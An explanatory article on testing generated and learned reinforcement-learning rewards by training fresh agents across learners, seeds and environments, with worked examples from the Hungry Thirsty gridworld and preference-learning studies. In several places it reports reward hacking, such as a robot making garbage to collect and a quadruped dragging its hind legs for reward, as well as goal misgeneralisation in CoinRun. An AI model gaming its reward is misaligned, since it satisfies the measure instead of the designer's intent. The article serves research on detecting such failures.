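# Testing a generated reward function across learners, random seeds and environments

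## What does it mean to test a reward by training many agents on it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. A reward function computes this reward as a number at every step. Researchers have mostly written these functions by hand, though they now often generate them with another program. Either way, the function can be wrong, and the agent may then collect plenty of reward through behaviour that the designer did not want, a failure that researchers call reward hacking. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) repeats a textbook example in which a robot rewarded for collecting garbage can earn more reward by making garbage to collect.

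To check a generated reward without asking people to judge it, researchers can train many agents on it with different algorithms, settings, random seeds and environments, and see whether the agents behave well each time. Consistently good behaviour is some evidence that the reward expresses what its designer intended. The strength of this evidence depends on what varies between runs and how the behaviour is measured.

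### Agents, rewards and where rewards come from

Researchers usually model the agent's task as a Markov decision process. At each time step the agent observes a state s and takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′. A transition function gives the probability of each possible s′, and the reward function r(s, a, s′) returns a number for the step. The agent's policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. Following the policy produces a trajectory τ, a sequence of states and actions, whose return is

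G(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training searches for a policy with the highest expected return.

Expected return ranks behaviours, and the ranking can be surprising. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives a driving example in which a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A driver who arrives safely nine times in ten and otherwise crashes has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. This reward therefore ranks driving with a one-in-ten chance of crashing above staying parked, which few designers would have intended.

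In most current work the policy is a neural network, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), used in most of the experiments below, adjusts its parameters. Each algorithm has hyperparameters, settings that the researcher fixes beforehand, such as the size of each adjustment. A random seed determines the chance elements of a run: the network's starting parameters, the actions the agent happens to try, and random events in the environment. In *Automated Reinforcement Learning (AutoRL)*, a survey of attempts to automate these choices, Parker-Holder, Rajan and colleagues (2022) describe reinforcement learning as extremely sensitive to hyperparameters and network design. They also point out that researchers often treat the discount factor as a hyperparameter, tuning it to make training work and then reporting undiscounted reward.

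The word "learner" below means an algorithm together with its hyperparameters, network and starting parameters, in short whatever turns a reward into a policy.

Programs generate rewards in several ways. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4 the source code of a simulated environment and a description of the task, and had it write the reward as Python code. The system samples 16 reward functions, trains an agent on each, then gives the model training statistics for the best one and asks for improved versions, for five rounds. This is a form of evolution, though older evolutionary methods don't use a language model. Meta-gradient methods start from a reward with adjustable parameters. They estimate how a small change in those parameters would alter the policy, and therefore the return on the original task reward, then adjust the parameters to increase that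 return.

A further route fits the reward to preferences. A person, or a program standing in for one, compares pairs of short clips of behaviour. In the version that McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, use, the reward is a neural network, and the algorithm fits it on the assumption that the labeller prefers clip 1 with probability

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)),

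where R₁ and R₂ are the summed rewards of the two clips. This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores.

### The procedure

Whatever its origin, the reward under test is the candidate reward. The test needs a second ingredient, a task metric, which is a separate measure of good behaviour that the agents do not train on. The steps are then:

1. Freeze the candidate reward, so that nothing in it changes from here on.
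2. Draw a set of learners and environments.
3. In each combination, train a fresh agent from scratch on the candidate reward.
4. Grade each trained agent by the task metric.
5. Look at the mean of the grades, their spread and the worst case.

Existing systems for generating rewards already do parts of this. Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, search over reward programs for simulated robots. They train a PPO policy from scratch for every candidate and compute task metrics from the simulator state, independently of the generated reward. Ma and colleagues train five PPO agents on each final reward, take the best task-metric value among ten checkpoints of each run, and average the five values. They use the same algorithm and hyperparameters for every reward on a given task, and the benchmark's creators had tuned those hyperparameters to make the human-written rewards work. The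 five runs therefore differ in little besides the random seed, although Ma and colleagues note that a reward's effectiveness depends on the algorithm and its settings. Using the best checkpoint also gives the same score to an agent that keeps performing well and one that performs well for a while and then collapses.

Muslimani and colleagues call training a policy and inspecting its behaviour the "rollout" method. They object that it is resource-intensive, that it judges policies only outside training (which matters if the agent has to behave decently while it learns), and that it can lead designers to fit the reward to one particular algorithm or environment. Training many different agents addresses this overfitting but takes even more resources.

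### Learning contexts and reward overfitting

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) made that last objection precise. It defines a learning context as an algorithm, its hyperparameter values and a Markov decision process without its reward. A learning context and a reward are together all that is needed to train a policy.

Let M(τ) be the task metric's score for a trajectory. As shorthand, write J(r, D) for the expected score of policies that learn from reward r in contexts from a collection D. A designer in practice tries out rewards in some small sample D₁ of those contexts. The reward r₁ is overfit to D₁ if there is an alternative reward r₂ such that

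J(r₁, D₁) > J(r₂, D₁)
J(r₁, D) < J(r₂, D).

The top line means that r₁ beats r₂ in the contexts the designer tested, and the bottom line means that r₁ loses to r₂ over the wider range of contexts. Booth and colleagues adapted the definition from supervised learning, where one model can fit the training examples better than another but predict new examples worse. In their version, rewards correspond to models and contexts correspond to examples.

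Suppose the metric runs from 0 to 100 and there are two algorithms, A and B. Agents trained on r₁ score 90 with A and 20 with B, while agents trained on r₂ score 80 and 70. A designer who only ever uses A will choose r₁, but r₁ averages 55 over both algorithms and r₂ averages 75, so r₁ is overfit to A. Suppose a third reward, r₃, scores 75 with each algorithm. Its mean equals that of r₂, so the definition, which uses expectations, does not separate the two. Someone who cannot choose the algorithm in advance would still want r₃ because its worst score is higher, so the procedure also uses the spread and the minimum.

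The definition of overfitting is comparative, so a reward that isn't overfit may still be a bad one. A reward that scores zero everywhere is never overfit, because it never beats anything, while one that does well everywhere can count as overfit if another reward does slightly better overall. Absolute grades therefore need to be reported as well. The result also depends on D, which the tester has to choose. A collection that includes algorithms incapable of learning the task would make every reward look bad, so Booth and colleagues assume in their experiments that each context can in general learn. Those experiments found overfitting to be common in a small gridworld. Booth and colleagues also concede that real designers do not sample contexts independently. Someone who has just tried a reward with one algorithm will probably try new settings of that algorithm before switching to another.

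### Testing the reward and testing the policy

When the environment changes, a researcher can test the reward by retraining, which means keeping the reward frozen and training a new, randomly initialised agent on it in the changed environment. Moving an already trained agent into that environment and observing what it does tests the agent's policy instead.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran both on a simulated four-legged "ant". Their method, AIRL, infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations. They compared it with GAIL, which imitates the expert without recovering a usable reward. GAIL's policy ran nearly as well as the expert on the intact ant. When the researchers disabled and shrank two front legs, the same policy failed to move forward and scored −58.8. A new agent trained on the disabled ant with AIRL's learned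 reward (in the version that depends only on the state) scored 130.3. It turned to face forward and crawled on its hind legs, whereas the best policy for the intact ant runs sideways. An agent trained the same way on the true reward scored 315.5. Retraining does not work with every reward. Agents trained on rewards from a third method, which had already done poorly on the original task, scored about −44.

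Later work kept this set-up. *f-IRL* (2020) used its learned reward to train a new agent on the disabled ant, and the agent learned to crawl, using its two disabled legs as supports. *OPIRL* (2021) trains a new agent if a method has recovered a reward, and transfers the already trained policy if it has not. This is a reasonable way to compare methods, but the scores are presented together as if they measured the same thing. A low score may reflect a bad reward or a policy that had no chance to relearn.

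The opposite mistake is to blame a reward for what a policy does after it is moved to a new environment. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game that gives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In the training levels the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level, consistently across training seeds. The reward was correct by construction, so a tester who rejected it because of this behaviour would have discarded a good reward. The agents had learned to go right, which in training was indistinguishable from getting the coin. When coins were placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents trained with the same reward went for the coin far more often. Langosco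 and colleagues call the failure goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the definition beyond reinforcement learning and adds the condition that the model must be capable of the intended goal in the new setting.

Retraining matters even when the environment stays the same. In preference learning, the reward and an agent develop together, since the agent's behaviour supplies the clips for comparison. McKinney and colleagues point out that this agent can end up behaving well even though the finished reward cannot train a new agent. In that case, they argue, the method has learned a policy, with the reward function as an aid during training, and it would be inaccurate to say it has learned a reward.

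### Why the test needs a task metric

High return on the candidate reward shows only that the learner optimized that reward well. Sadikoglu and colleagues describe a four-legged robot that is told to trot. It may learn to pull itself along with its front legs while its hind legs drag, and still earn a high reward for forward motion. Detecting this requires a separate measure of trotting. Their measure multiplies scores for staying upright, keeping to the commanded speed, coordinating the feet and moving smoothly.

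Even if such a metric exists, it may be hard to train on directly. It is often sparse, giving 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Devidze explains that an agent that receives no reward has nothing to learn from, so it acts more or less at random until it succeeds by accident, which can take extremely long, and even then it is hard to tell which actions deserved the credit. Other metrics are slow or laborious to evaluate, for instance when someone has to watch a video of each attempt. Booth and colleagues note that some metrics can't be broken down into a reward for each step.

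Ma and colleagues adopt a formal problem statement from earlier work that includes this division. A fitness function F scores any finished policy, and the designer can query it only by submitting policies. The task is to find a reward such that a policy trained on it gets the highest F. Ma and colleagues also train agents directly on the metric as a baseline. For one of their two benchmarks, they report (generated − sparse) / |human − sparse|, where the three terms are the metric scores after training on the generated reward, on the metric itself and on an expert's reward. A value of zero means that agents trained on the generated reward scored the same as agents trained on the metric.

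Some researchers try to do without a ready-made metric. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) describes a system that generates its own evaluation functions, but the paper still reports results relative to agents' performance with each task's original reward, over four seeds. Muslimani and colleagues don't train agents. They measure how well a reward's ranking of trajectories agrees with a person's, so their method requires human judgment.

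A metric still only approximates what the designer wants, and two reasonable metrics can disagree badly. In the trotting task of Sadikoglu and colleagues, one earlier reward-generation method scored 4.61 out of 5 when a video-language model rated video of the robot, but 9.8% on the metric computed from the simulator.

### A correct optimum, an easy lesson and a match with intent

A good grade in the test can reflect three properties of a reward that do not always go together.

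A candidate reward may have the right optimal policy, meaning that any policy that maximises the reward also does best on the task. Booth and colleagues say that such a reward "encodes the task". In their gridworld, Hungry Thirsty, food is in one corner and water in another, and the agent can eat only when it is not thirsty. Task performance is the number of time steps the agent spends not hungry. If a reward gives at least as much for being hungry but not thirsty as for being fed, the optimal policy is to stand at the water and drink for ever.

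A reward may also be easy to learn from, which is separate from having the right optimum. A task's sparse metric has the right optimum by definition but can be nearly useless for training. Potential-based shaping adds the term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward, where Φ is any function of the state. This leaves the optimal policies unchanged but can greatly change how fast an agent finds them. Training on a reward with the wrong optimum can also produce better results. Langosco and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents with limited experience or computation often did better on the true reward after training on a proxy for it.

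Finally, the reward may match the designer's intent. Muslimani and colleagues define this as how well a reward preserves a person's preferences over mediocre and bad behaviour as well as the best. Two rewards with the same optimal policy can differ in whether they score a crash lower than a delay. Trained agents seldom reach the optimum, so such differences affect their behaviour.

A trained agent's grade depends on both what behaviour the reward favours most and how easily a learner can find it, and the grade reflects the intended behaviour only as well as the metric does. In a small gridworld, the first two can be separated. Booth and colleagues use value iteration, which computes a near-optimal policy from the known transition function, so the result doesn't depend on how well an agent learns. This isn't possible for a simulated robot with dozens of joints, where a low grade could mean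 either that the reward favours bad behaviour or that the learner failed to find the good behaviour that the reward favours. Comparing learners can help distinguish these cases. Suppose two agents train on the same candidate reward in the same environment, and one behaves well and the other badly. If the well-behaved agent also earns more of the candidate reward, the other agent's learner fell short. If the badly behaved agent earns more, the reward ranks the two in the wrong order, and a stronger learner is unlikely to help.

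## Does a reward that works for one algorithm work for another?

In the most direct experiment on this question, Booth and colleagues trained agents on thousands of rewards in a small gridworld. Rewards that worked for one algorithm usually did not work for another, and were hardly more likely to do so than any other reward. Part of this result comes from how they scored the agents, though, and several of the rewards that failed had the right optimal policy.

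### The Hungry Thirsty task

The Hungry Thirsty gridworld has 4 × 4 or 6 × 6 squares and some internal walls, with food and water in two random corners. An episode lasts 200 steps, and on each step the agent moves in one of four directions, eats or drinks. The agent can't eat while it is thirsty, and eating removes hunger for only one step. When it isn't thirsty, it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 per step and stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry ("fed steps" below).

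Every reward in the experiments consists of four numbers, [a, b, c, d], one for each condition the agent can be in:

- a: hungry and thirsty
- b: hungry, not thirsty
- c: fed, thirsty
- d: fed, not thirsty

In this notation the task metric is [0, 0, 1, 1]. An agent that maximises it goes to the water when thirsty and to the food otherwise. No term depends on location, so a designer can't reward the agent for walking towards the food, which leaves little room for shaping. A designer can still reward quenched thirst or penalise hunger, and both make the task easier for many algorithms.

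### Ranking the same rewards under different learners

For the hyperparameter experiment, Booth and colleagues let each number take one of nine values from −1 to 1. They discarded rewards under which drinking forever is clearly the best policy (those with b at least as large as both c and d), which left 5,196. The learner was Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated future return for every action in every state. They compared three discount factors (0.99, 0.8 and 0.5) and two learning rates (0.25 and 0.05), which set the size of each correction to the table. For each reward, they trained ten agents per setting for 2,000 episodes. The reward's score was the total number of fed steps during training, averaged over the ten agents.

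Neural networks take minutes per agent to train, so the algorithm experiment used only 107 rewards. Human experts wrote them all, and each had the right optimal policy in easy layouts. For each reward, each of four algorithms (Q-learning, DDQN, A2C and PPO) trained ten agents for 5,000 episodes. DDQN replaces the Q-learning table with a neural network and learns from a store of past experience. A2C and PPO adjust the policy directly, using a network that estimates how good each state is.

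To compare the rankings they used a rank correlation, Kendall's τb. It looks at every pair of rewards and asks whether both learners put the pair in the same order. With P pairs in the same order and Q in the opposite order, and no ties,

τb = (P − Q) / (P + Q).

Suppose four rewards score 90, 80, 60 and 10 with one learner and 40, 70, 50 and 20 with another. The first reward scores higher than the second and third with the first learner, but lower than both with the second learner. The other four of the six pairs keep their order, so τb = (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. Ties change the denominator slightly. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. The last column below supplements the published figures with the share of pairs in the same order, which is (1 + τb)/2.

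| Rewards | Learners compared | τb | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,196 | γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 0.07 | 53.5% |
| 5,196 | γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 0.04 | 52% |
| 5,196 | γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 0.12 | 56% |
| 5,196 | learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 | 55.5% |
| 107 | PPO and A2C | 0.25 | 62.5% |
| 107 | PPO and DDQN | −0.04 | 48% |
| 107 | PPO and Q-learning | 0.13 | 56.5% |
| 107 | A2C and Q-learning | −0.08 | 46% |
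| 107 | A2C and DDQN | −0.01 | 49.5% |
| 107 | DDQN and Q-learning | −0.06 | 47% |

Knowing which of two rewards did better at γ = 0.99 predicts which does better at γ = 0.8 about as well as a coin toss. The results from PPO and A2C, the two most similar algorithms in the set, correlate most strongly. A tester who already has PPO results therefore probably learns more by adding DDQN than A2C. The other correlations between algorithms are too small to distinguish from zero with 107 rewards.

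### One reward, two algorithms

The reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0] worked far better for DDQN than for A2C. Its values seem sensible, with a small penalty for being hungry and thirsty, a small reward for quenched thirst and the largest reward for being fed and not thirsty. Over 5,000 episodes, DDQN agents trained on it averaged 232,055 fed steps, or 46 per episode. A2C agents averaged 107, or about one every 47 episodes.

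An extreme gap selected from many noisy comparisons is likely to shrink when the comparison is repeated, so Booth and colleagues ran this one another 30 times. Their 90% Hoeffding bounds, a conservative kind of confidence interval, were 94,790 to 182,944 for DDQN and −29,040 to 59,114 for A2C. (The calculation ignores that a count can't be negative.) The midpoints are about 139,000 and 15,000, or 28 and 3 fed steps per episode. The gap shrank from more than two thousandfold to ninefold, which is still large, and a separate significance test gave p < 0.01.

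The paper doesn't describe what the A2C agents were doing, but they may have stayed at the water, where an agent can collect 0.2 on every step by drinking. To discover anything better, an agent has to leave, reach the food before it gets thirsty and happen to eat there. Until it has done so a few times, leaving appears to earn less than staying. DDQN may have learned to leave because it can replay a rare meal from its replay buffer many times.

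Later results from the same gridworld support this reading. Muslimani and colleagues trained agents on 17 rewards, taken or adapted from the ones the experts wrote for the earlier paper. They used Q-learning and two similar algorithms, SARSA and Expected SARSA, with 18 combinations of learning rate and exploration rate, ten seeds each, for 10,000 episodes. Twelve of the rewards give zero or less for being hungry but not thirsty, and agents trained on those finished with averages between 30 and 52 fed steps per episode. The best possible policy in one easy layout gets about 96. The other five rewards give a positive value for that state, and agents trained on them finished with averages between 1.1 and 1.6. One of the five, [−0.2, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0], differs from the reward above only in its first number.

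### Thirty experts design a reward

To see whether designers run into this in practice, Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, an hour to solve Hungry Thirsty. Each participant chose a reward, an algorithm and hyperparameters, trained at least three agents, and submitted the best combination. The ten best submissions earned a $10 bonus. Participants tried 4.1 rewards on average, and 97% shaped the reward, although all the available algorithms could learn from the plain task metric.

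The researchers then retrained agents on every reward each expert had tried, using DDQN, PPO and A2C with fixed settings. They counted a submitted reward as overfit if one of the expert's discarded rewards beat it by more than 20,000 fed steps (four per episode) with at least one of the three algorithms. Of the 22 experts who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfit.

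This criterion is generous because a discarded reward only has to outperform the submitted one with any one of three algorithms. The formal definition of overfitting also requires that the submitted reward be better with the expert's own algorithm, which this criterion doesn't check. In an appendix, Booth and colleagues use a stricter criterion that compares averages over the three algorithms, and find that 11 of 24 experts (46%) had overfit.

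One participant, P20, tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, and then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031. Divided by 100, the submitted reward is [−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1], close to the one P20 discarded. Multiplying a reward by a positive number never changes which policy is optimal, but it changes the size of the errors a neural network learns from. The larger scale may well explain most of the drop in score.

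Another participant, P28, submitted [−1.0, −0.05, −0.25, 1.0]. It averaged 8,793 over the three neural-network algorithms, which is fewer than two fed steps per episode. Muslimani and colleagues also tested this reward, and their table-based agents finished training on it with 37 fed steps per episode. The algorithm was not the only difference, since the later set-up also trained for twice as long, but a designer who saw only one result would draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

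Choosing between finished rewards doesn't seem much easier than writing them. Muslimani and colleagues showed 11 practitioners two rewards at a time, along with an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. The practitioners picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time, and 93% of the time when they also saw a score for how well each reward agreed with the ranking.

### Why a valid reward stops being valid when the food is far away

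Besides testing for overfitting, which concerns how well agents learn from a reward, Booth and colleagues used value iteration to check whether the submitted rewards had the right optimal policy. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards (83%) passed, but 14 (47%) did when food and water were as far apart as possible.

P23's reward, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], passes in the easy layouts and fails in the hardest. P23 used the 4 × 4 grid, where the distance is three steps at best and nine at worst. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.5 on every step. A trip to the food can be measured against that:

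- Walking to the food without being thirsty also earns 0.5 per step, so it costs nothing.
- Each step spent fed and not thirsty earns 1.0, a gain of 0.5.
- Each step spent hungry and thirsty on the way back earns −0.05, a loss of 0.55.

If the food is three steps away, the agent has a 0.9³ = 0.73 probability of reaching it before becoming thirsty, and it then spends about nine steps fed and not thirsty. The expected gain per trip is 0.73 × 9 × 0.5 = 3.3. The roughly three steps it spends hungry and thirsty subtract 1.6, so the trip is worthwhile.

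With the food nine steps away, the chance of arriving in time is 0.9⁹ = 0.39 and the expected gain is 1.7. The agent now spends nearly seven steps hungry and thirsty, which costs 3.7. The policy that maximises P23's reward is therefore to stay at the water, where the agent starves. (This sum ignores discounting and the end of the episode, but it agrees with what the researchers found by value iteration.)

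Each of P23's four numbers is reasonable as a judgment of how good it is to be in that condition. But rewards add up over time, and a small reward on every step outweighs a larger one that takes many steps to reach. Most of the experts (83%) made comments during the session that showed they were rating how good each condition was, and only 30% talked about how reward accumulates. P23 was among the 30%, and warned aloud that an agent might prefer to "accumulate positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food".

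Drinking is an instrumental goal, useful only because it makes eating possible. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how rewarding instrumental goals can speed up learning, because the agent gets feedback more often, but can also leave the agent repeating such a goal forever.

The same arithmetic applies to the DDQN and A2C example. On the 6 × 6 grid, [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0] favours eating when the food is five steps away but staying at the water when the food is sixteen steps away, the largest distance. A wrong optimum could therefore explain failures in the hardest layouts, but not why A2C did so much worse than DDQN on the same task. The ten A2C agents averaged 107, which means that none of them learned to eat regularly in any layout they met.

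### What the low correlations mean

The score adds up fed steps over all of training, so it depends on both how quickly an agent learns and how well it performs in the end. Suppose one reward gets agents to 50 fed steps per episode after 500 episodes, and another takes 4,500. After 5,000 episodes the agents perform equally well, but the scores are 225,000 and 25,000. Booth and colleagues conclude from their results that fast learning may depend on the pairing of a reward with an algorithm, rather than on the reward alone.

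Muslimani and colleagues report final performance and accumulated performance separately for the 17 later rewards, so we can check how much the mixing matters. The two measures rank the rewards almost identically, with 131 of the 136 possible pairs in the same order (τb = 0.93). Agents trained on the lowest-ranked rewards still couldn't do the task after 10,000 episodes, so slow learning alone doesn't explain the low rankings.

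Yet at least one of them had the right optimum. The reward [−0.05, 0.2, 1.0, 1.0] favours trips to the food even at nine steps, with an expected gain of 3.1 against a loss of 1.7 by the arithmetic used for P23. But agents trained on it finished with 1.6 fed steps out of 200.

The hyperparameter experiment provides an even clearer example. The reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] gives the same penalty in every condition except being fed and not thirsty, so the only way to do well on it is to eat as much as possible. In 1,000 further runs, Q-learning agents scored about 94,000 on it with γ = 0.8 and about 12,600 with γ = 0.99. The more far-sighted agents did worse, the opposite of what one would expect if the goal were at fault. A likely reason is that they have to learn values much further from zero. A penalty of 1 on every step for ever is worth −1/(1 − γ), which is −5 at γ = 0.8 and −100 at γ = 0.99.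 If the table starts at zero, its values need many more small corrections to reach −100 than −5, and until then untried actions look better than tried ones.

Booth and colleagues re-ran the six rewards whose scores differed most between discount factors. Five of them did badly at γ = 0.99, and all five penalize hunger by at least 0.5.

The sixth reward function, [−0.05, −0.1, 1.0, 0.5], did badly at γ = 0.5 for a different reason. It scored about 99,000 at γ = 0.99 and 10,000 at γ = 0.5. Its penalty for being hungry but not thirsty is slightly larger than its penalty for being hungry and thirsty. With γ = 0.5, staying hungry and thirsty for ever is worth −0.05/(1 − 0.5) = −0.1. Drinking and then walking to the food gives a reward of −0.1 per step on the way, and the value of the meal halves with each step. Even at three steps the total is about −0.14, so the best policy is never to drink.

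An agent that goes thirsty here has learned the optimal policy for its reward and discount factor. Changing the discount factor can change which policy is optimal under the same reward. Low correlations between discount factors therefore combine failures to learn with changes in the optimal policy, and the table doesn't separate the two. Changing the learning rate, or changing the algorithm while keeping the discount factor fixed, leaves the optimal policies unchanged, so differences in those comparisons have to come from learning.

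Some of the disagreement may also be noise. If many rewards are about equally good or equally useless, ten agents per reward are too few to rank them reliably, and τb will be low even if no reward's performance depends on the learner. Training two separate batches of agents with the same learner and computing τb between them would test this. The published tables don't include this comparison, so it is unclear how far the figures are below the achievable maximum. The repeated runs show large differences between learners for particular rewards, but not how common such differences are.

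Some of the top rewards also work well across settings, which the full ranking obscures. When Booth and colleagues re-ran the best rewards 1,000 times, the winner for a given setting beat the winners from other settings in 16 of 18 comparisons. Both exceptions involve the same reward, [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], which won at γ = 0.99. It did at least as well as the γ = 0.5 winner at that setting, and at γ = 0.8 it scored about 107,000 against that setting's winner's 88,000. This reward is the task metric multiplied by 0.55, minus 0.05. It clearly lost at the higher learning rate, with about 54,000 against 77,000. In the algorithm experiment, the best reward for both PPO and A2C was the task metric itself. In this gridworld, at least, the rewards that worked best across settings were the ones closest to the task metric.

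All of this evidence comes from one small domain, in which a trustworthy metric was available and every algorithm could learn from it directly. In the algorithm experiment, each algorithm also ran with a single set of default hyperparameters for every reward. The other experiment shows that hyperparameters can decide whether a reward works, so a reward that scored low with A2C at a learning rate of 0.001 and a discount factor of 0.99 might have worked with other settings.

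### Tuning the reward and the learner together

A designer who only needs one good agent can search for the reward and the hyperparameters together. Booth and colleagues suggested this, noting that automated methods usually optimise the reward first, then keep it fixed while optimising everything else. In *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) tried it on larger tasks: landing a simulated spacecraft, controlling two walking robots (Ant and Humanoid) and wiping a table with a robot arm.

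They first mapped how hyperparameters and reward weights interact. In the landing task, they paired each of three PPO hyperparameters with each of three reward weights, such as the weight on the craft's tilt, and tried 100 values of both, with ten seeds per combination. The best setting of one depended on the other, more strongly for some pairs than others. This is evidence from outside the gridworld that rewards and learners can't be judged separately.

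Dierkes and colleagues use a search with two loops. The inner loop trains an agent on a weighted sum of reward terms, using PPO or another common algorithm, SAC. The outer loop scores the agent by a separate task objective, such as distance walked or dirt removed, and proposes new weights and hyperparameters. They repeated each search with five seeds and evaluated each winning configuration with ten new ones. Searching for weights and hyperparameters together significantly outperformed the baselines in half of the environments, most clearly on Humanoid and the wiping task, and was competitive in the others, with little extra computation. They also tried scoring agents by their mean task score minus its standard deviation, which produced much more consistent agents with similar or better average scores.

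Tuning a reward and hyperparameters together is a good way to get a task done, but it makes the resulting reward weaker evidence about intent. The search selects a reward because it works with one particular set of hyperparameters, which is little evidence that it would work with any other. Testing this would require freezing the reward and training new agents on it with learners not used in the search. For this reason, Booth and colleagues recommend keeping two rewards, one to specify the problem and one to treat as a hyperparameter of the algorithm.

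When a reward fails with a new learner, longer training can help show whether the learner was just slow. But longer training can also make performance worse. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tests a method that learns a correction to a faulty reward. New agents with new seeds reached near-optimal performance on the corrected rewards in simulated traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic response. In glucose monitoring, however, performance deteriorated when training continued for many more steps than the method had used while learning the correction, so a tester who stopped at the original number of steps would have missed the problem.

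## Can a learned reward train a new agent from scratch?

Many rewards in Hungry Thirsty stopped working when the algorithm changed. A reward learned from data can fail to train a new agent from scratch even when the algorithm and settings stay the same. Researchers have seen this in gridworlds, Atari games and simulated robots. Other learned rewards train new agents well, including one whose original agent performed worse than random.

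### How a reward comes to depend on its agent

In preference learning, one agent supplies the clips to be labelled. McKinney and colleagues call this agent the sampler, and it trains on each new version of the reward before it supplies more clips. The labeller in their experiments is a program that has access to the true reward and draws its answers from the Bradley–Terry model, so the labels contain random errors but no systematic ones. McKinney and colleagues grade both the sampler and the retrained agents by the true reward.

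The sampler learned the basics from early versions of the reward, which were trained mostly on clips of clumsy behaviour, so the final version only has to maintain its skill. A new agent starts with random movements and has only the final version to learn from. Comparisons of those early clips are still in the data, but they may be a small share of it.

Training a new agent from scratch on a learned reward can fail in two ways. The reward may give poor guidance in the bad states where the agent begins, so the agent never reaches the good ones. The reward network may also happen to give high outputs in states that the sampler never visited, and the agent may find those states and stay there.

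### Better samplers, worse retrained agents

In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot whose true reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for large actions, McKinney and colleagues found what looks like the first problem. They varied the sampler's training budget, up to 8 million steps, and kept the number of comparisons at 2,000. For each budget, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five new agents on each resulting reward. As the budget rose, the samplers got better and the retrained agents got worse. A researcher who looked only at samplers would have picked the budget whose rewards trained the worst new agents.

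The likely reason is that the high-budget sampler produced too few clips of poor movement. Reward learning took 50 rounds of about 40 comparisons each. The sampler trained for 20,000 steps between rounds with a budget of 1 million steps, and for 160,000 with a budget of 8 million. The high-budget sampler ran well after a few rounds, so most of the later comparisons were between two clips of good running. In the example datasets that McKinney and colleagues plotted, the 8-million-step clips cluster at high true reward, while the 1-million-step clips cover the range much more evenly. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward network overfits to good running and gives poor feedback to an untrained agent. They didn't test this directly, for instance by adding clips of clumsy movement to the high-budget data.

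This was a fairly easy retraining test. The true reward is close to a linear function of the network's inputs, so it is easy to learn. The new agents also used the same algorithm (SAC) and hyperparameters as the sampler, so little changed except the random seed.

The effect did not appear in a 10 × 10 gridworld, where retrained agents did slightly better than their samplers and a larger budget did not significantly harm them. The learned rewards drifted away from the true one after about 400,000 steps, as measured by EPIC, a distance between reward functions that is unaffected by shaping and scale. Evidently the drift was in places that didn't affect the best route. McKinney and colleagues think partial failure is unlikely in a small gridworld because the sampler either finds the optimal policy in every round or explores so little that reward learning fails altogether.

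### Falsely high rewards in unvisited states

A second 20 × 20 gridworld, "stay inside", shows the other problem. A wall with a two-cell gap separates an inner room from an outer one, and the agent gets reward for staying in the inner room. Samplers usually stay there, so the comparisons contain little information about the outer room, and the network's output for cells in the outer room is largely arbitrary.

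When the reward was a single network, some of the retrained agents across 20 seeds did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and scored close to zero. McKinney and colleagues computed a near-optimal policy directly from each frozen reward instead of training an agent by trial and error, so a weak learner can't explain these failures. In the failed cases, the reward had the wrong optimum. This can happen if just one cell in the outer room has a falsely high reward that exceeds any available inside.

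The failures disappeared when McKinney and colleagues used an ensemble of five reward networks. They trained each network on a different resampling of the comparisons, put the outputs on a common scale and averaged them. All the retrained agents then did at least as well as their samplers. The samplers' performance hardly changed, so a study without retraining would have found almost no benefit from the ensemble.

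A rough calculation shows why averaging helps. Suppose that the network's errors in about 200 outer cells are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The largest of them will be about 2.7 on average. Averaging five networks with independent errors divides the standard deviation by √5, which reduces the largest error to about 1.2. If instead the errors of any two networks have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the average is

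√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/5).

With ρ = 0.5 the largest error is still about 2.1, and adding more networks can't bring it below about 1.9.

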